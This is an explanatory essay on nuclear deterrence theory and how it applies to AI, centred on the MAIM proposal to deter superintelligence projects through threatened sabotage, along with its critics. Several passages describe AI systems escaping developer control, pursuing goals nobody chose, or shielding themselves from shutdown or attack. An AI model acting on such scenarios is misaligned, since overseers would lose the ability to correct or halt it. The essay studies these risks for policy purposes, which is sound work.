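# Mutual assured destruction and AI: whether some AI capabilities are destabilising enough to deter or forbid

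## How mutual assured destruction works and what makes a capability destabilising

Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each of two nuclear powers can destroy the other even after being struck first. MAD has shaped relations between Washington and Moscow since about 1960. It holds because neither side can find and destroy all of the other's nuclear weapons before some are launched. Nine states now have nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that these states held 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of those warheads were on high-alert ballistic missiles, nearly all of them American or Russian.

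Some strategists think that advanced artificial intelligence could take away a nuclear state's ability to strike back. Others worry that it could give one government, or an AI system that no government controls, more power than any rival could resist. Some want rival states to deter projects to build such AI by threatening to sabotage them, while others want states to ban the projects by treaty. A third group rejects both approaches and wants either its own country to build such AI first or societies to make themselves less vulnerable to harm. All of them borrow ideas from nuclear strategy, and much of their disagreement is about how well those ideas apply to AI.

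### Striking second

A country deters nuclear attack with the force that would survive its enemy's best first strike. Having such a force is called a second-strike capability. In the late 1950s, many Western politicians and writers thought nuclear peace was automatic because both sides had the bomb and neither would dare to attack. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, disagreed in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). He considered a journalist's remark that ten hydrogen bombs on ten obsolete bombers would be enough to deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Even if the bombers stood at ten separate bases, in shelters that could survive anywhere outside the bomb crater, he put the chance of one of them surviving a Soviet attack at about one in a million.

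Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense for most of the 1960s, made this official doctrine. In the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, McNamara (1967) defined assured destruction as a reliable ability to do unacceptable damage to any aggressor, even after absorbing a surprise attack, which meant "certainty of suicide" for the attacker. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200 weapons averaging over a megaton each, and 400 of them, delivered on the Soviet Union, would destroy over a third of its population and half its industry. The United States could therefore lose four-fifths of its alert weapons and still carry out the threat. McNamara also defined the opposite idea, a disarming first strike, as eliminating the victim's retaliatory forces rather than merely firing first.

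Having weapons that survive is only part of the job. Wohlstetter listed six hurdles that a retaliatory force has to clear:

1. It must operate year after year in peacetime, within a budget and without accidents.
2. It must survive the attack.
3. Its commanders must make the decision to retaliate and get the order through.
4. Its bombers or missiles must have the range to reach enemy territory.
5. They must penetrate the enemy's active defences.
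6. They must destroy their targets in spite of shelters and evacuation.

An enemy who can reliably stop the force at any one of these has defeated it.

### How states protect the force

Nuclear powers protect their weapons by hiding, moving, burying and duplicating them. The United States does most of this through its "triad" of submarines, land-based missiles and bombers. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the triad began largely because each military service wanted a share of the arsenal, and that the strategic rationale came later.

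Nuclear-armed submarines are very hard to find, as Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast. The search area covers tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and sounds that carry over long distances arrive distorted, against a noisy background. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. One submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker who finds all but one has probably still lost. The United States has 14 such submarines, and Britain relies on submarines alone for its nuclear deterrent.

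Russia and China also hide missiles by mounting them on mobile launchers, large trucks that move often and can shelter in tunnels or under bridges and netting. American governments judged that voters would not put up with nuclear missiles on the highways.

A silo is an underground concrete launch tube whose location is known, so it depends on its strength for protection. Bunn and Tsipis (1983), in *The Uncertainties of a Preemptive Nuclear Attack*, calculated that a half-megaton warhead would have to explode within about 300 metres of an American Minuteman silo to destroy its missile. An attack on silos would therefore use up a lot of weapons, which is the main argument for keeping them. The Heritage Foundation's *America's Strategic Deterrent* argues that an enemy would have to commit a nearly prohibitive share of its best weapons to the American missile fields before it could hope to gain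 anything. China seems to see some merit in silos too: Kristensen and Korda cite a US assessment that it has loaded more than 100 missiles into three new silo fields.

All of these weapons depend on command systems, which are the sensors, headquarters and radio links through which leaders learn of an attack and order a reply. A submarine cannot deter an attack if launch orders never reach it. The United States once kept rockets in Minuteman silos with transmitters in place of warheads. These could broadcast launch orders from high altitude even if the usual networks were gone, and the Soviet Union built a counterpart. Leaders can also authorise commanders in the field to launch on their own, but this raises the risk of a launch without cause.

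Lalwani and Winter-Levy identify three ways a state could undo mutual assured destruction. It could destroy its rival's whole arsenal at once, cut the rival's command network so that surviving weapons never launch, or build defences good enough to stop any that do.

### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

If both sides' forces are vulnerable, waiting is the reckless choice. Wohlstetter compared this situation to a gunfight in a Western, where the man who draws first survives and the other dies. The economist Thomas Schelling built a theory on the comparison. As Michael Gerson recounts in Colby and Gerson's *Strategic Stability* (2013), Schelling saw that fear of an attack can cause one. Even if neither side wants a war, one may strike because it expects the other to strike, and the other may be about to do so only because it expects the same of the first.

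Vulnerable forces also leave leaders very little time to think. In 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, complained about American bombers flying over the Arctic with nuclear weapons. He pointed out that meteors and electronic interference produced images on Soviet radars too, and asked what would happen if both air forces took off at once because of them. Admiral Arleigh Burke argued that a force able to survive an attack would give leaders time to think, which also supported the US Navy's case for missile submarines.

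In Colby and Gerson's volume, the nuclear policy scholar James Acton defines two kinds of stability. A crisis is stable if neither side has, or thinks it has, a reason to use nuclear weapons first for fear that the other is about to. An arms race is stable if neither side adds to or improves its arsenal for fear that its opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a future crisis. Acton regards the two as one phenomenon on different timescales. A frightened state can launch within minutes or hours, put its forces on alert within days, move weapons over months, and build them over years. Nikita Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly, it seems, because he had learned that Washington had examined a first-strike plan the summer before. In a *Draft Memorandum* to President Johnson, McNamara interpreted the new Soviet silos and the Soviet interest in mobile missiles as attempts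 to protect a retaliatory force against an American first strike.

Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first in a crisis or by racing to build more arms. Diplomats often use the phrase more loosely, to mean peace between nuclear powers or harmony in general, but the narrow sense makes it easier to ask how a given weapon affects stability. A capability is destabilising if it raises the incentive to strike first, to strike preventively or to race, even if nobody ever uses it.

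This leads to conclusions that sound perverse. Schelling called a weapon "good" if it could hurt people but not damage the other side's strategic forces, and "bad" if it gave an advantage to whoever fired first. McNamara told the Senate he was pleased that the Soviet Union was building retaliatory forces the United States could not destroy. When some listeners asked why an American defence secretary would want that, the answer was that Soviet leaders would have no reason to consider attacking unless they believed their own forces were vulnerable.

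### A worked example

In a simplified example, two states each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and neither has submarines or bombers. An attacker needs two warheads to be sure of destroying one silo, and the victim does not launch before the warheads land.

If each missile carries one warhead, a disarming first strike is impossible. An attacker that fires its whole arsenal and destroys 50 of the victim's 100 silos has no missiles left, while the victim still has 50.

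Suppose two rivals each have 100 missiles in silos, each missile carries ten warheads that can hit separate targets, and destroying a silo takes two warheads. Either side could destroy all 100 of the other's silos with 200 warheads, which fit on 20 missiles, and still have 80 missiles carrying 800 warheads. Each side therefore gains by firing first, and each knows that the other does too.

| Warheads per missile | Missiles needed to destroy 100 silos | Attacker's missiles left | Victim's missiles left |
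|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 (it has only 100) | 0 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 67 | 33 | 0 |
| 10 | 20 | 80 | 0 |

An article in War on the Rocks measures the advantage of attacking by dividing the number of warheads on each target by the number needed to destroy it. If destroying a missile takes two warheads, the ratio is a half for a missile carrying one warhead and five for a missile carrying ten. A ratio above one favours the attacker, because each warhead fired destroys more than one. Putting multiple warheads (MIRVs) on a missile makes it both a better attacker and a more valuable target, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Rise and Semi-Fall of MIRV* observes. A state may do this without aggressive motives. If it expects only a handful of its missiles to survive an attack, it will want those few to carry as many warheads as possible.

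The ten-warhead case resembles missiles that both superpowers deployed. The Soviet SS-18 carried ten warheads, and the American Minuteman III originally carried three. The United States later cut its silo missiles to one warhead each, citing the destabilising effect of multiple warheads, and finished in June 2014, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2015). It kept multiple warheads on its submarine missiles, where an attacker cannot as easily destroy many warheads with a few of its own. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals, expired in February 2026, and the Congressional Research Service reports that experts are debating whether the United States should put extra warheads back on its missiles.

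A real attack would go worse for the attacker than the table suggests. Bunn and Tsipis estimated that one of the more accurate Soviet warheads of 1983, if it worked perfectly, had a 63 per cent chance of destroying a Minuteman silo, and that two had an 86 per cent chance. At a plausible missile reliability of 75 per cent, the figure for two falls to 72 per cent, which in the example would leave 28 silos with 280 warheads in them. The actual result could differ from this expected value because some errors, such as a wrong estimate of local gravity or unexpected winds over the target, would push many warheads off course in the same direction, and nobody can rehearse an attack by 2,000 warheads to find out. Bunn and Tsipis concluded that an attacker has to consider the worst plausible outcome as well as the likely one, and that this uncertainty is a powerful deterrent. Multiple warheads therefore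 made a first strike look less bad compared with waiting, which is the comparison that matters in a crisis, but did not make it attractive in itself.

### Why a shield or a map can be destabilising

At a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, McNamara lectured the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, on why missile defences were dangerous. The National Security Archive (2021) describes Kosygin as bemused. His reaction is understandable, because missile defences do not kill people.

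The example shows why missile defences worried McNamara. Suppose one side builds a system that can shoot down 300 warheads. It would be nearly useless against a full attack by 1,000, but it could stop all 280 that survive a first strike. The system is therefore most useful to a state that has already attacked, and a rival that sees it being built has good reason to build more missiles or plan to launch sooner. Moscow came to agree, and the two governments limited such defences in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

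Information can have the same effect. A sensor network that located every missile submarine would destroy nothing by itself, but its owner already has warheads that can destroy a submarine once they know where it is. What keeps the submarine safe is ignorance, and the sensors remove it. This is why arguments about AI and nuclear weapons so often concern data processing and not explosives. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list a "transparent ocean" and the tracking of mobile launchers among the AI-enabled advances that might erode MAD. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI.)

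Information can also reduce tension. Schelling wanted each side to be able to see for itself that the other was not preparing to attack, which was the idea behind President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal for mutual aerial inspection. Moscow objected that the photographs would help an attacker choose targets. Both points were sound, because the same photograph may steady a crisis by showing that missiles are idle and worsen it by showing exactly where to hit them.

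Fear of a capability can be destabilising before the capability exists. Acton notes that fears of a disarming strike matter whether or not they are technically justified. Pimpale (2026) applies this to AI in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, arguing that major powers will have reason to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning if they merely come to think that a rival's AI-assisted research may weaken their deterrents.

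### Costs, threats and timing

Whether a state can keep up with a rival's countermeasures depends partly on the cost-exchange ratio, which is what one side must spend to cancel each dollar of the other's spending. In an example from Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so the defender spends ten dollars for each dollar of offence and cannot win the race. If AI cut the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile stayed at $1 million, the ratio would fall to one to ten and the defender could win easily. Wohlstetter used the same reasoning in 1958 to argue against scattering bombers over ever more bases, since an extra base cost far more than the extra weapon needed to hit it. Wohlstetter also warned that errors in cost estimates were nearly always optimistic, noting that the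 estimated cost of one missile had risen from about $35,000 in 1949 to some $2 million in 1957. Pimpale's interceptor prices are for the mid-2030s and deserve similar suspicion.

Deterrence by denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens a penalty beyond failure. A silo that takes two warheads to destroy deters by denial because it makes a disarming strike less likely to succeed. The threat to burn the attacker's cities deters by punishment. MAD needs both, since only forces that survive a first strike can punish the attacker. The two are easier to separate with AI projects. A state could threaten to wreck a rival's data centre, which is denial, or to impose sanctions or retaliate militarily against the rival for having built it, which is punishment.

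A pre-emptive attack answers an assault that the attacker believes is imminent, whereas a preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, when no assault is on the way. Wohlstetter's gunfighters are an example of pre-emption. Soviet war planners in the 1960s also planned to pre-empt, and assumed that the Americans did too. Preventive attacks between nuclear powers have less precedent, but the idea has long been tempting. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that Washington in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. An attack on an unfinished AI project would nearly always be preventive.

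### How much does MAD explain?

Scholars dispute how much credit MAD deserves for the absence of all-out war between great powers since 1945. One rival explanation, which Pimpale mentions, is a nuclear taboo: American and Soviet leaders had grave humanitarian reservations about these weapons, apart from any fear of retaliation. The Russian arms-control scholar Alexey Arbatov gives part of the credit to diplomacy. In *Nuclear Deterrence* (2019), he argues that deterrence supports peace only alongside negotiated limits on weapons, and that without them it feeds arms races and can cause the confrontations it is meant to prevent. Even Schelling never held that the design of weapons was the main cause of war or peace. The dispute will probably not end, because there is only one Cold War to reason from. It affects how much anyone should expect from a version of MAD for AI, especially one without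 similar treaties.

### Four kinds of AI

Narrow AI is an AI system built for one task or domain. The usual example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has helped researchers look for drugs. Narrow systems are not necessarily harmless, since a program that picks submarine noises out of sonar recordings would also be narrow.

General AI can do most kinds of cognitive work with a single system. The leading language models are already quite general. They write software and have produced new results in mathematics and physics, and their developers are training them in engineering. People often reserve the term "artificial general intelligence" for a system that matches humans across the whole range of cognitive work, though they disagree about where that threshold lies. This generality is awkward for strategists because the same model can help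 both a company and an air force design a satellite.

Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, does not yet exist. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that its owner could use it to speed up the invention of every later weapon, so it would be a mistake to see it as just one more weapon. A rival of that owner would face new submarine sensors, interceptors and cyberweapons all at once, perhaps too quickly to develop the kind of countermeasures that have preserved nuclear deterrence so far.

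Many people expect superintelligence to arrive through intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design their successors. Today, human researchers do this work with AI help. Hendrycks and colleagues ask the reader to imagine one AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, and then to copy it 10,000 times. If all that labour sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and a rival one year behind would lag by the equivalent of ten years of progress at the ordinary pace. Bottlenecks such as scarce chips or slow experiments might keep the gain smaller.

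### Two ways a superintelligence project could threaten rivals

In the first, the project works and its owner keeps control. Hendrycks and colleagues separate two degrees of success. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its rivals in most respects, for example by shutting down their power grids, but their nuclear weapons would still limit what it could demand. A "strategic monopoly" removes that limit. Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can prevail over every rival, including nuclear-armed ones. The difference between the two is whether rivals can still carry out an effective second strike, so it matters a great deal whether AI can defeat one.

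In the second, nobody keeps control of the systems, which improve faster than their developers can check them and end up pursuing goals that no government chose. Hendrycks and colleagues regard loss of control as the default result of a full-speed recursion under present safeguards. That is a judgement about systems no one has built, and others put the risk much lower. If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, such a system would endanger the state that built it as well as its rivals.

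A foreign government watching the project may not know which of these it is looking at, and it loses in both cases. It also has to decide how to respond before the project is finished, because afterwards it may be too late. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that some leaders in this position will consider sabotage or an attack on the data centres.

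## The case for deterring superintelligence projects with the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If every government expects its rivals to wreck a superintelligence project before it can succeed, no government has much reason to start one. They call this deterrence regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) and the attacks "maiming".

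Their paper came out in March 2025, and Hendrycks explained the timing that month in a podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). Models that reason through problems step by step were improving quickly, and China had nearly caught up with the United States. That weakened the case for a "Manhattan Project", in which the United States would build superintelligence first and then tell other countries what to do. Hendrycks also doubted that anyone could keep such a project secret. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers went missing.

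MAIM is one part of a wider strategy. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* (Hendrycks directs the centre) lists the other two parts as nonproliferation, which roughly means keeping advanced AI chips away from terrorists, and competitiveness, which roughly means making more of the chips at home.

### The argument step by step

The case for MAIM has three premises and a conclusion:

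1. A rival's superintelligence threatens a state's survival whether or not the rival can control it.
2. Threatened states will not wait for the project to succeed.
3. Large AI projects are easy to disable.
4. A state that bids for AI dominance should therefore expect its rivals to disable the project.

If leaders believe the conclusion in advance, they never make the bid.

The first premise covers both dangers described earlier. Hendrycks notes that Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, whom he ranks as the three most cited AI researchers, all think developers might lose control of an intelligence recursion. If developers keep control, the premise is much stronger for a strategic monopoly than for subnuclear dominance, which would leave the weaker state with its nuclear deterrent.

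A rival cannot easily tell beforehand which of the two a project would achieve, because the weapons that separate them do not exist yet. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, expect powerful states to see any rival with sole access to superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. Adam Khoja, a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, has suggested that this later essay may make the case better than the original paper did.

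Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, object that the danger comes from a large gap between countries, which may never open. The United States was only about six months ahead of China when they wrote, and China could probably steal American models. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Schmidt argued in a Washington speech, reported by Fortune (2025), that even a competitor six months behind might then have to consider bombing the leader's data centres.

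The second premise is partly about trust. Hendrycks and Khoja write that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, because nobody could hold the United States to it afterwards. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney considers whether the United States could write into the rules governing its AI systems that they must never help to overthrow a foreign government, and must block any attempt to build a system without that rule. He doubts that Washington would accept such a tight constraint. He also points out that even if the United States were certain to defeat China, it might still leave it alone, for instance because a few surviving warheads could reach American cities. Beijing would then be staking its survival on the United States deciding that an attack was not worth the damage, which, under the premise, great powers do not do.

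Leaders might not carry out the threat. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable. To reverse that, leaders would need to be very confident that AI was about to make a rival dominant. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that norms follow strategic realities, and that MAD would have sounded absurd to most people in 1930. They add that intelligence agencies and cyber commands already have the job of spying on rivals' technology and preparing to disrupt it. This is a good reason to expect espionage and perhaps cyberattacks, but a much weaker reason to expect missile strikes, which no agency treats as routine.

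States with weak AI industries may have the strongest motives to stop a rival's superintelligence project. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed published alongside *Superintelligence Strategy*, remarks that Vladimir Putin has little chance of obtaining the technology first. Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a country in Russia's position might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models.

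For the third premise, Hendrycks and Khoja point to the size of frontier projects, which need billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres too large and hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Fixing these weaknesses would be slow and would set a company back against its competitors.

Critics doubt that the damage would last. Wildeford and Delaney note that a developer can rebuild a data centre or move its work elsewhere, and may learn to spread training across many sites. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, RAND strategist Michael Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. That is a strong objection to any plan for destroying a country's AI industry, but MAIM requires only interrupting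 one leading project for long enough to let rivals catch up or to force negotiations. In estimating how likely MAIM is, Delaney treats a delay of six months as enough. Still, a state would have to repeat the sabotage each time its rival recovered, probably against better defences.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a sequence of increasingly severe actions that a state can take in a dispute. The one in *Superintelligence Strategy* has five rungs:

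1. Espionage, to find out what a rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, which slows a project without revealing who is responsible.
3. Overt cyberattack, which the victim can recognise as an attack.
4. Physical attack on data centres.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

A state would start with mild measures and escalate only if the rival continued its project. Hendrycks thinks leaders could stop well short of physical attacks, which he told Frazier and colleagues would be "pretty needless". Hendrycks and Khoja also see escalation as a way to communicate, because each step shows the rival that concern is growing and that worse could follow. Delaney agrees that escalating gradually would leave time to negotiate. This assumes that both sides rank the steps in the same order and interpret each one correctly.

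### Keeping the standoff stable

Hendrycks and colleagues propose several measures to keep the standoff stable, because they do not expect it to stay stable on its own. One is to make the escalation ladder clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on an AI project for the start of a war. Each side's readiness to sabotage the other's projects should be common knowledge, meaning that both sides know of it and know that the other knows. Deterrence only works on leaders who weigh consequences, which is one reason for keeping large stocks of AI chips away from extremist groups. They also want states to improve their cyber capabilities, so that leaders can stop a project without using missiles. That makes a physical attack less likely, but it also makes the decision to attack easier.

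Another measure is to build large data centres far from cities. Hendrycks compares this to "city avoidance" in nuclear planning, which means aiming weapons at the other side's military bases rather than its population. A data centre that shares a city's power supply could draw the city's inhabitants into a dispute over AI. Remote sites would reduce the harm from an attack, and therefore the pressure to retaliate. They would also make the threat easier to believe, since a leader is more likely to order an attack that kills nobody.

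Hendrycks and colleagues want AI projects to remain exposed to sabotage, because a project that nobody can stop frightens rivals into acting early. Wohlstetter gave the opposite advice about American bombers, which he wanted to shelter because exposed forces invited attack. On the podcast, Hendrycks argued against trying to make AI companies' security good enough to keep out a superpower. He said this would take many years, drive away much of the workforce, and make rivals more nervous because they could no longer see what the companies were doing.

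This advice is hard to reconcile with the nonproliferation part of the strategy, which calls for security that keeps dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. The two aims are compatible only if security can stop these groups but not a foreign intelligence service. The gap between their abilities may be wide today, but it will narrow if AI gives small groups the skills of large agencies.

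Inspection would let states check on each other without relying only on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could examine a data centre's work on site and report only whether it broke the agreed limits, which would protect commercial and military secrets. They think the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to let inspectors in. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent for rivals giving up some secrecy for stability, but the parties signed it in 1992, after the Cold War had ended. Moscow had refused when Eisenhower proposed the idea at the height of the rivalry.

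A joint off-switch would go further by giving more than one state the means to halt a project. A state that could switch off a rival's dangerous project would not need to sabotage it, just as a state that could inspect the project would have less need to spy on it. But a state could also use the switch in a dispute over Taiwan or tariffs, so governments would want strict conditions on its use before they allowed anyone to install it.

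Finally, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to threaten only destabilising projects and to leave alone data centres that merely run AI products for consumers. Otherwise, a large and growing part of every modern economy would be a target, which no government would accept. This restraint requires states to tell the two kinds of project apart, which is hard when both can run on the same chips.

### How MAIM differs from MAD

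Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he used the acronym MAIM largely to allude to MAD, and that the two differed in many ways. Between nuclear rivals, MAIM would exist alongside MAD, so a government planning to sabotage a rival's AI project would still have to take the rival's nuclear weapons into account.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| When a state acts | After a nuclear attack | Before a rival's project succeeds |
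| What it responds to | A missile launch | Gradual progress in AI |
| Main form of deterrence | Punishment | Denial |
| Need to identify the attacker | Essential | Not needed to stop a project |
| What each side leaves exposed | Its population | Its AI projects |
| What each side protects | Its retaliatory weapons | Its cities, by moving data centres away |

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence most in its timing. A government with a secure second strike can wait until it is attacked, but one that relies on sabotage has to act before the superintelligence is finished, because the finished system might protect itself and its owner from any further attack. MAIM therefore resembles the reliance on vulnerable bombers that Wohlstetter feared. This difference in timing is the basis for Mazarr's complaint that MAIM "inverts the true logic" of the Cold War, since MAIM makes threatening to strike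 first a permanent policy.

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption and compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. That label fits only if a state about to become the only one with superintelligence already counts as an imminent threat. This may be true when a project is in the last weeks of recursive self-improvement, but it is harder to argue when the data centre is still half-built.

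A missile launch is also a single event that radar can detect, whereas AI improves from one model to the next. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and to arrive in some fields long before others. Hendrycks and colleagues propose recursion as the step that should trigger a response. It is a separate question whether recursion is distinct enough to serve as a trigger.

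A threat of denial, unlike one of punishment, may give a state little reason to stop. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whose criticism Hendrycks and Khoja quote, point out that a state loses its project whether it gives it up or continues and suffers a maiming attack. If a government thinks it has a one-in-five chance of finishing before anyone can stop it, and failure would leave it no worse off than giving up, it might as well try. The threat works only if a failed attempt leaves the state worse off than no attempt, perhaps because the money is gone or because the dispute has escalated dangerously.

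Hendrycks and Khoja do not think a state would continue despite the response they describe, but they argue that MAIM would be useful even if one did. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, would push developers towards safer ones. Money spent on defences would not be available for research. A state that hardened its project and refused to negotiate would also reveal its intentions, which would justify a firmer response. These points are reasonable, but they support a more modest claim than the numbered argument does, because they imply that MAIM would slow and redirect a determined rival without necessarily stopping it.

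Hendrycks and Khoja say of attribution (working out who carried out an attack) that a state can fear sabotage without knowing who would be behind it. This is right about denial, because sabotage can set a project back whether or not the victim knows who did it. But they also want early acts of sabotage to communicate a rival's growing concern, and a victim that mistakes sabotage for an accident won't get that message. Even if it recognises the sabotage, it may blame the wrong country, so a state that wants to send a warning has to let the victim know who sent it.

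### Does MAIM need the conditions that made MAD work?

Wildeford and Delaney attribute the success of MAD to seven conditions:

1. A nuclear attack is a clear red line.
2. The victim can see the attack coming.
3. The victim knows who launched it.
4. The victim's ability to retaliate will very probably survive.
5. The retaliation will very probably succeed.
6. Governments are unlikely to lose control of their nuclear weapons.
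7. Both sides understand all of this.

They conclude that MAIM lacks a clear red line, visibility, attribution and mutual understanding, and that the other three conditions are doubtful. MAD depends on near-certainty that a bid for dominance would meet an effective response. Any one of MAIM's gaps might be tolerable, but together they make such a response much less certain.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM never relied on these conditions. They say Wildeford and Delaney judge it as a system of retaliation, when its purpose is to stop a project before there is anything to retaliate for. They add that MAD has worked even though conditions have often fallen short of its assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure second strikes. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article who defends the paper argues that some of the objections seem to imagine AI systems attacking each other's countries,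 whereas MAIM is about states sabotaging AI projects. The commenter adds that a state that lost its own project could generally still sabotage another state's.

The reply fully addresses the condition that retaliation must survive a first strike, but it does much less to address visibility and the chance of success, which matter more to a preventive regime than to a retaliatory one. A nuclear power that misses the first sign of an attack can still retaliate an hour later, whereas a state that notices a rival's superintelligence too late, or whose sabotage fails, may get no second chance. The same reader concedes that poor visibility and doubts about whether an attack would work make MAIM less stable than MAD, but argues that neither is a serious problem as long as security is poor and frontier data centres are few.

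MAIM's proponents are partly responsible for critics reading it as a threat of retaliation. The op-ed in TIME urged the United States to make clear that any destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". Six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja wrote that MAIM does not depend on retaliation.

### A prediction and a policy

The case for MAIM contains two claims, and one can accept either without the other. The descriptive claim is that rivals can already sabotage each other's AI projects, or soon will be able to. The normative claim is that states ought to preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it safer. Wildeford and Delaney complain that the original paper blurs the two claims, and the reader who defended the paper agreed that it could have been clearer.

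The descriptive claim also varies between statements. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes MAIM as the default regime, while the op-ed published that week predicts that it will become the default as nations recognise the possibility. On the podcast later that month, Hendrycks said he was describing where the world might be in the future, not how Chinese officials were thinking at the time.

The weaker versions are easier to defend. In 2025 the United States and China had the means to disrupt each other's AI projects, and if the first premise is right they would have a motive. Deterrence also requires the target to expect an attack. If no one in Washington believes that China would sabotage an American project, the threat will not deter the project, though an actual attack might still stop it.

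Delaney estimates how likely the prediction is to hold if the United States leads and China threatens. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a sole American superintelligence to leave China almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will sabotage American AI development badly enough to delay it by six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent. Adding ten percentage points to each estimate raises the result to 39 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15. The original argument leaves the last step, in which the United States backs down, mostly implicit. Disabling a project once produces a stable standoff only if its owner then decides to stop. If the owner fights back, the result is war.

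MAIM could be a good policy even if the prediction is unlikely to be true. Delaney compares three outcomes: MAIM leads to nuclear war, MAIM leads to a long joint slowdown, or China does nothing and the United States races ahead alone. The comparison depends heavily on the chance of solving alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Suppose that chance is 80 per cent in a slowdown and 40 per cent in a race. Suppose also that a future shared with China is as good as one dominated by the United States, that a nuclear war and a misaligned superintelligence are equally worthless, and that the race itself carries no risk of war. MAIM is then the better policy if its own risk of nuclear war is below 50 per cent. If the chance of solving alignment in a race is 72 per cent, that risk must be below 10 per cent. People who agree about deterrence may therefore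 disagree about MAIM because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

Some practical advice reverses depending on whether one prefers MAIM or a race. Someone who prefers MAIM would place data centres in remote areas, leave them open to foreign spying and make sure the Chinese government understood the dangers of superintelligence. Someone who prefers a race would harden and disperse the data centres and promise severe retaliation for any attack. Delaney notes that both should want research into verification and alignment, and closer US government monitoring of domestic AI development.

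The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours an international halt, describes the policy in *Refining MAIM* as including limits on the threatening country's own AI development as well as sabotage of other countries' projects. Delaney expects that the United States would escalate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own. He also thinks that a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own projects in exchange for limits on American ones.

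### How the standoff is supposed to end

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want to prevent superintelligence for ever. In the conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, they hope that AI short of superintelligence will spread through the economy and make countries richer, giving them more to lose from conflict. If relations improve enough, states could begin a slow recursion together, under multilateral supervision, with little tolerance for risk and an agreement on how to share the benefits.

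Until then, Hendrycks says, competition would continue in other areas, such as robotics, chips and drones. He does not expect AI companies to hold back voluntarily, because he thinks competitive pressure determines most of what they do, and he would prefer activists to focus on lobbying governments. Wang, one of his co-authors, moved to Meta's new superintelligence effort within four months of the paper's release, in a reorganisation that Goldman (2025) covers in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*.

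Hendrycks and Khoja think MAIM needs to last only for some years, until states can replace it with a more stable, verifiable arrangement. They argue that the threat of sabotage would make such an arrangement possible. Wary governments are unlikely to accept a voluntary halt unless they can detect and stop cheating, and they are unlikely to build the tools to do so without a pressing reason. Knowing that a rival could disable their projects would give them that reason.

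## The case for forbidding superintelligence by international agreement

Nuclear weapons do nothing until someone orders a launch, so two rivals can both own them for decades and deter each other. People who want to ban superintelligence think it could act without orders. If nobody knows how to control it, they argue, giving each side its own would create two chances of disaster rather than a balance.

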